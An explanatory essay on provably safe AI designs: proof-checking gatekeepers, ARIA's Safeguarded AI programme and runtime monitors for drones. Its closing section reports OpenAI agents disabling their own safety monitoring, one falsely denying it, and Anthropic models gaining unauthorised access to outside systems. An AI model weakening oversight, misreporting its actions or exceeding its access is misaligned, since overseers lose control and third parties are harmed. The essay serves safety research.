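A more ambitious proposal would let an AI system act only after a program has checked a proof that its actions are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such designs. Each has a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification in that world model. The strongest form of evidence is a proof that covers every input. Weaker forms put an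 upper limit on the probability of a violation, or estimate such a limit with an accuracy that improves with more computation.

In an electricity grid, for example, the world model could cover the lines, the generators and the range of possible demand. The specification could limit the chance of a blackout to one in a million per day. An AI system would propose a controller and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small trusted program called the gatekeeper would check the proof before the grid used the controller. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the AI system that wrote it would not need to be trustworthy.

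Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver. This is limited evidence that the car fails less than once per million miles, because a car that failed at exactly that rate would have a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. The car's failure rate may also rise if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

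Combining several checks helps only if their failures are independent. In that case, two detectors that each miss one danger in a thousand would both miss the same danger only one time in a million. Two language models trained on similar text may well miss the same dangers, so it isn't safe to assume the one-in-a-million rate for them.

Bridge engineering is a hopeful but imperfect precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. But people change their behaviour in response to an AI system, unlike the steel, stone and loads that bridge theory describes.

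### Objections to the gatekeeper

Writing the specification is one obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications at once or a probability distribution over them. This reduces reliance on any one definition but does not help with a kind of harm that all the specifications omit.

The world model may be harder still. Their definition requires it to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. An engineer modeling a power grid can do this by assuming the highest plausible demand. The equivalent for an agent that writes emails is to assume that a reader might do anything after reading one. Almost any email could then lead to harm, so the gatekeeper would reject almost all of them. A less cautious model would let emails through, but the guarantee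 would then depend on predicting what readers will do.

Learning the world model from data would save work but would not remove this problem. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate predictions do not establish that a world model is safe to use. The model's errors can spread into decisions and persist through later updates. Planning can also make rare errors matter more, because a planner that picks the best-looking of a thousand plans will tend to choose one whose results the model overestimates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning a simplified symbolic model alongside the predictive one, with a measurable error between them, so that software can verify plans on the simpler model. The proposal is a research vision and still needs evidence that the measured error applies to new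 situations.

It is unclear whether anyone can verify a general-purpose model. Zheng and colleagues call this goal "technically remote" and say that for many open-ended tasks it is difficult even to state what the proof should show. This is a strong objection to trying to prove that a chatbot will always behave well, but a weaker one to the grid example, where the gatekeeper verifies a particular controller rather than the model that wrote it.

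### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build a gatekeeper of this kind in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on funded projects lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications among the intended uses.

The programme had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, but cancelled that work in late 2025. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that companies' models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

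The original plan also aimed to build political agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the updated programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview, events also disproved the idea that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. These reasons count against the gatekeeper as a near-term policy, but they do not show that it would fail technically, because the programme did not carry out the larger demonstrations that could have tested it.

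Ammann now directs the programme, which runs until the end of 2027, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. The programme is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write mathematical models, specifications and proofs. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. Their aims include protecting code on millions of Android devices and containing AI agents.

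Cybersecurity suits the method because software has exact rules, so the world model is much less of a problem than it is with people. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A proof has to cover every case, whereas an AI system can sometimes pass a set of tests without solving the underlying problem. Ammann points out that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine carefully. Faster proof-writing therefore does little to solve the two hardest parts of the original proposal, the specification and the world model.

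### Capability without authority

Zheng and colleagues propose a more modest course in their October 2026 agenda. They separate a model's capability from its authority and limit the authority with the Simplex architecture, using emergency braking or hovering as the backup.

The new difficulty is that the monitor needs something it can check. A rule against landing near people is about people and distances, but a camera supplies only pixels. In this scheme, learned software turns the images into a symbolic world model, an explicit list of objects, positions and relationships. NeuroSymLand, one of the agenda's examples, does this for a drone. Its perception software produces statements with probabilities attached, and a separate reasoning step uses them to judge possible landing sites.

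Each statement should include its source, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is valid, and the software should be able to report "unknown". The monitor can then restrict the drone when uncertainty rises, before the drone breaks a rule.

A symbolic description can still be wrong. If the network leaves a pedestrian off the list, the drone may land on someone even if every later step of the reasoning is correct. Zheng and colleagues treat this as one of four main research problems. The others are turning vague instructions such as "select a safe landing site" into precise rules, combining proofs with test results, and keeping the safety case valid as models and conditions change. Where no one can prove that the description matches the world, they rely on testing, but they stress that a threshold chosen from tests is not a formal guarantee.

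They also use foundation models to help with the engineering. A model can propose a rule for the monitor or translate a program, and an independent tool checks the result. If the check fails, the model gets the counterexample and tries again. TARGET, a system they cite, takes a similar approach to testing. A language model converts traffic regulations into a restricted formal language, other software checks the result, and a simulator runs the corresponding driving scenarios.

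The agenda starts with tasks like these, whose answers a program can check, then moves to combinations of components, complete autonomous vehicles, and finally direct verification of unrestricted general-purpose models. This order is sensible because it allows useful results before the hardest proof is complete. But the agenda is about vehicles, drones and robots, which can usually brake, hover or land as a backup. It does not provide a backup action for an agent that negotiates a contract or advises a patient.

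### What recent incidents add

In October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents weakened safety monitoring during ordinary work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be a "benign" form of over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

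Whatever the explanation, these agents had enough access to alter their own oversight, so the assumption that a learner cannot get around the boundary was false. OpenAI is addressing this access by working to make monitoring harder for models to disable.

Isolation can also fail through human error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a misconfiguration connected a supposedly sealed test environment to the internet, and the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

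An outside review suggests that little of the present safety case comes from boundaries. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, examined Anthropic's argument that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

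If that judgement is right, the reassurance weakens as models improve, and Anthropic has to make the safety case again for each more capable model.
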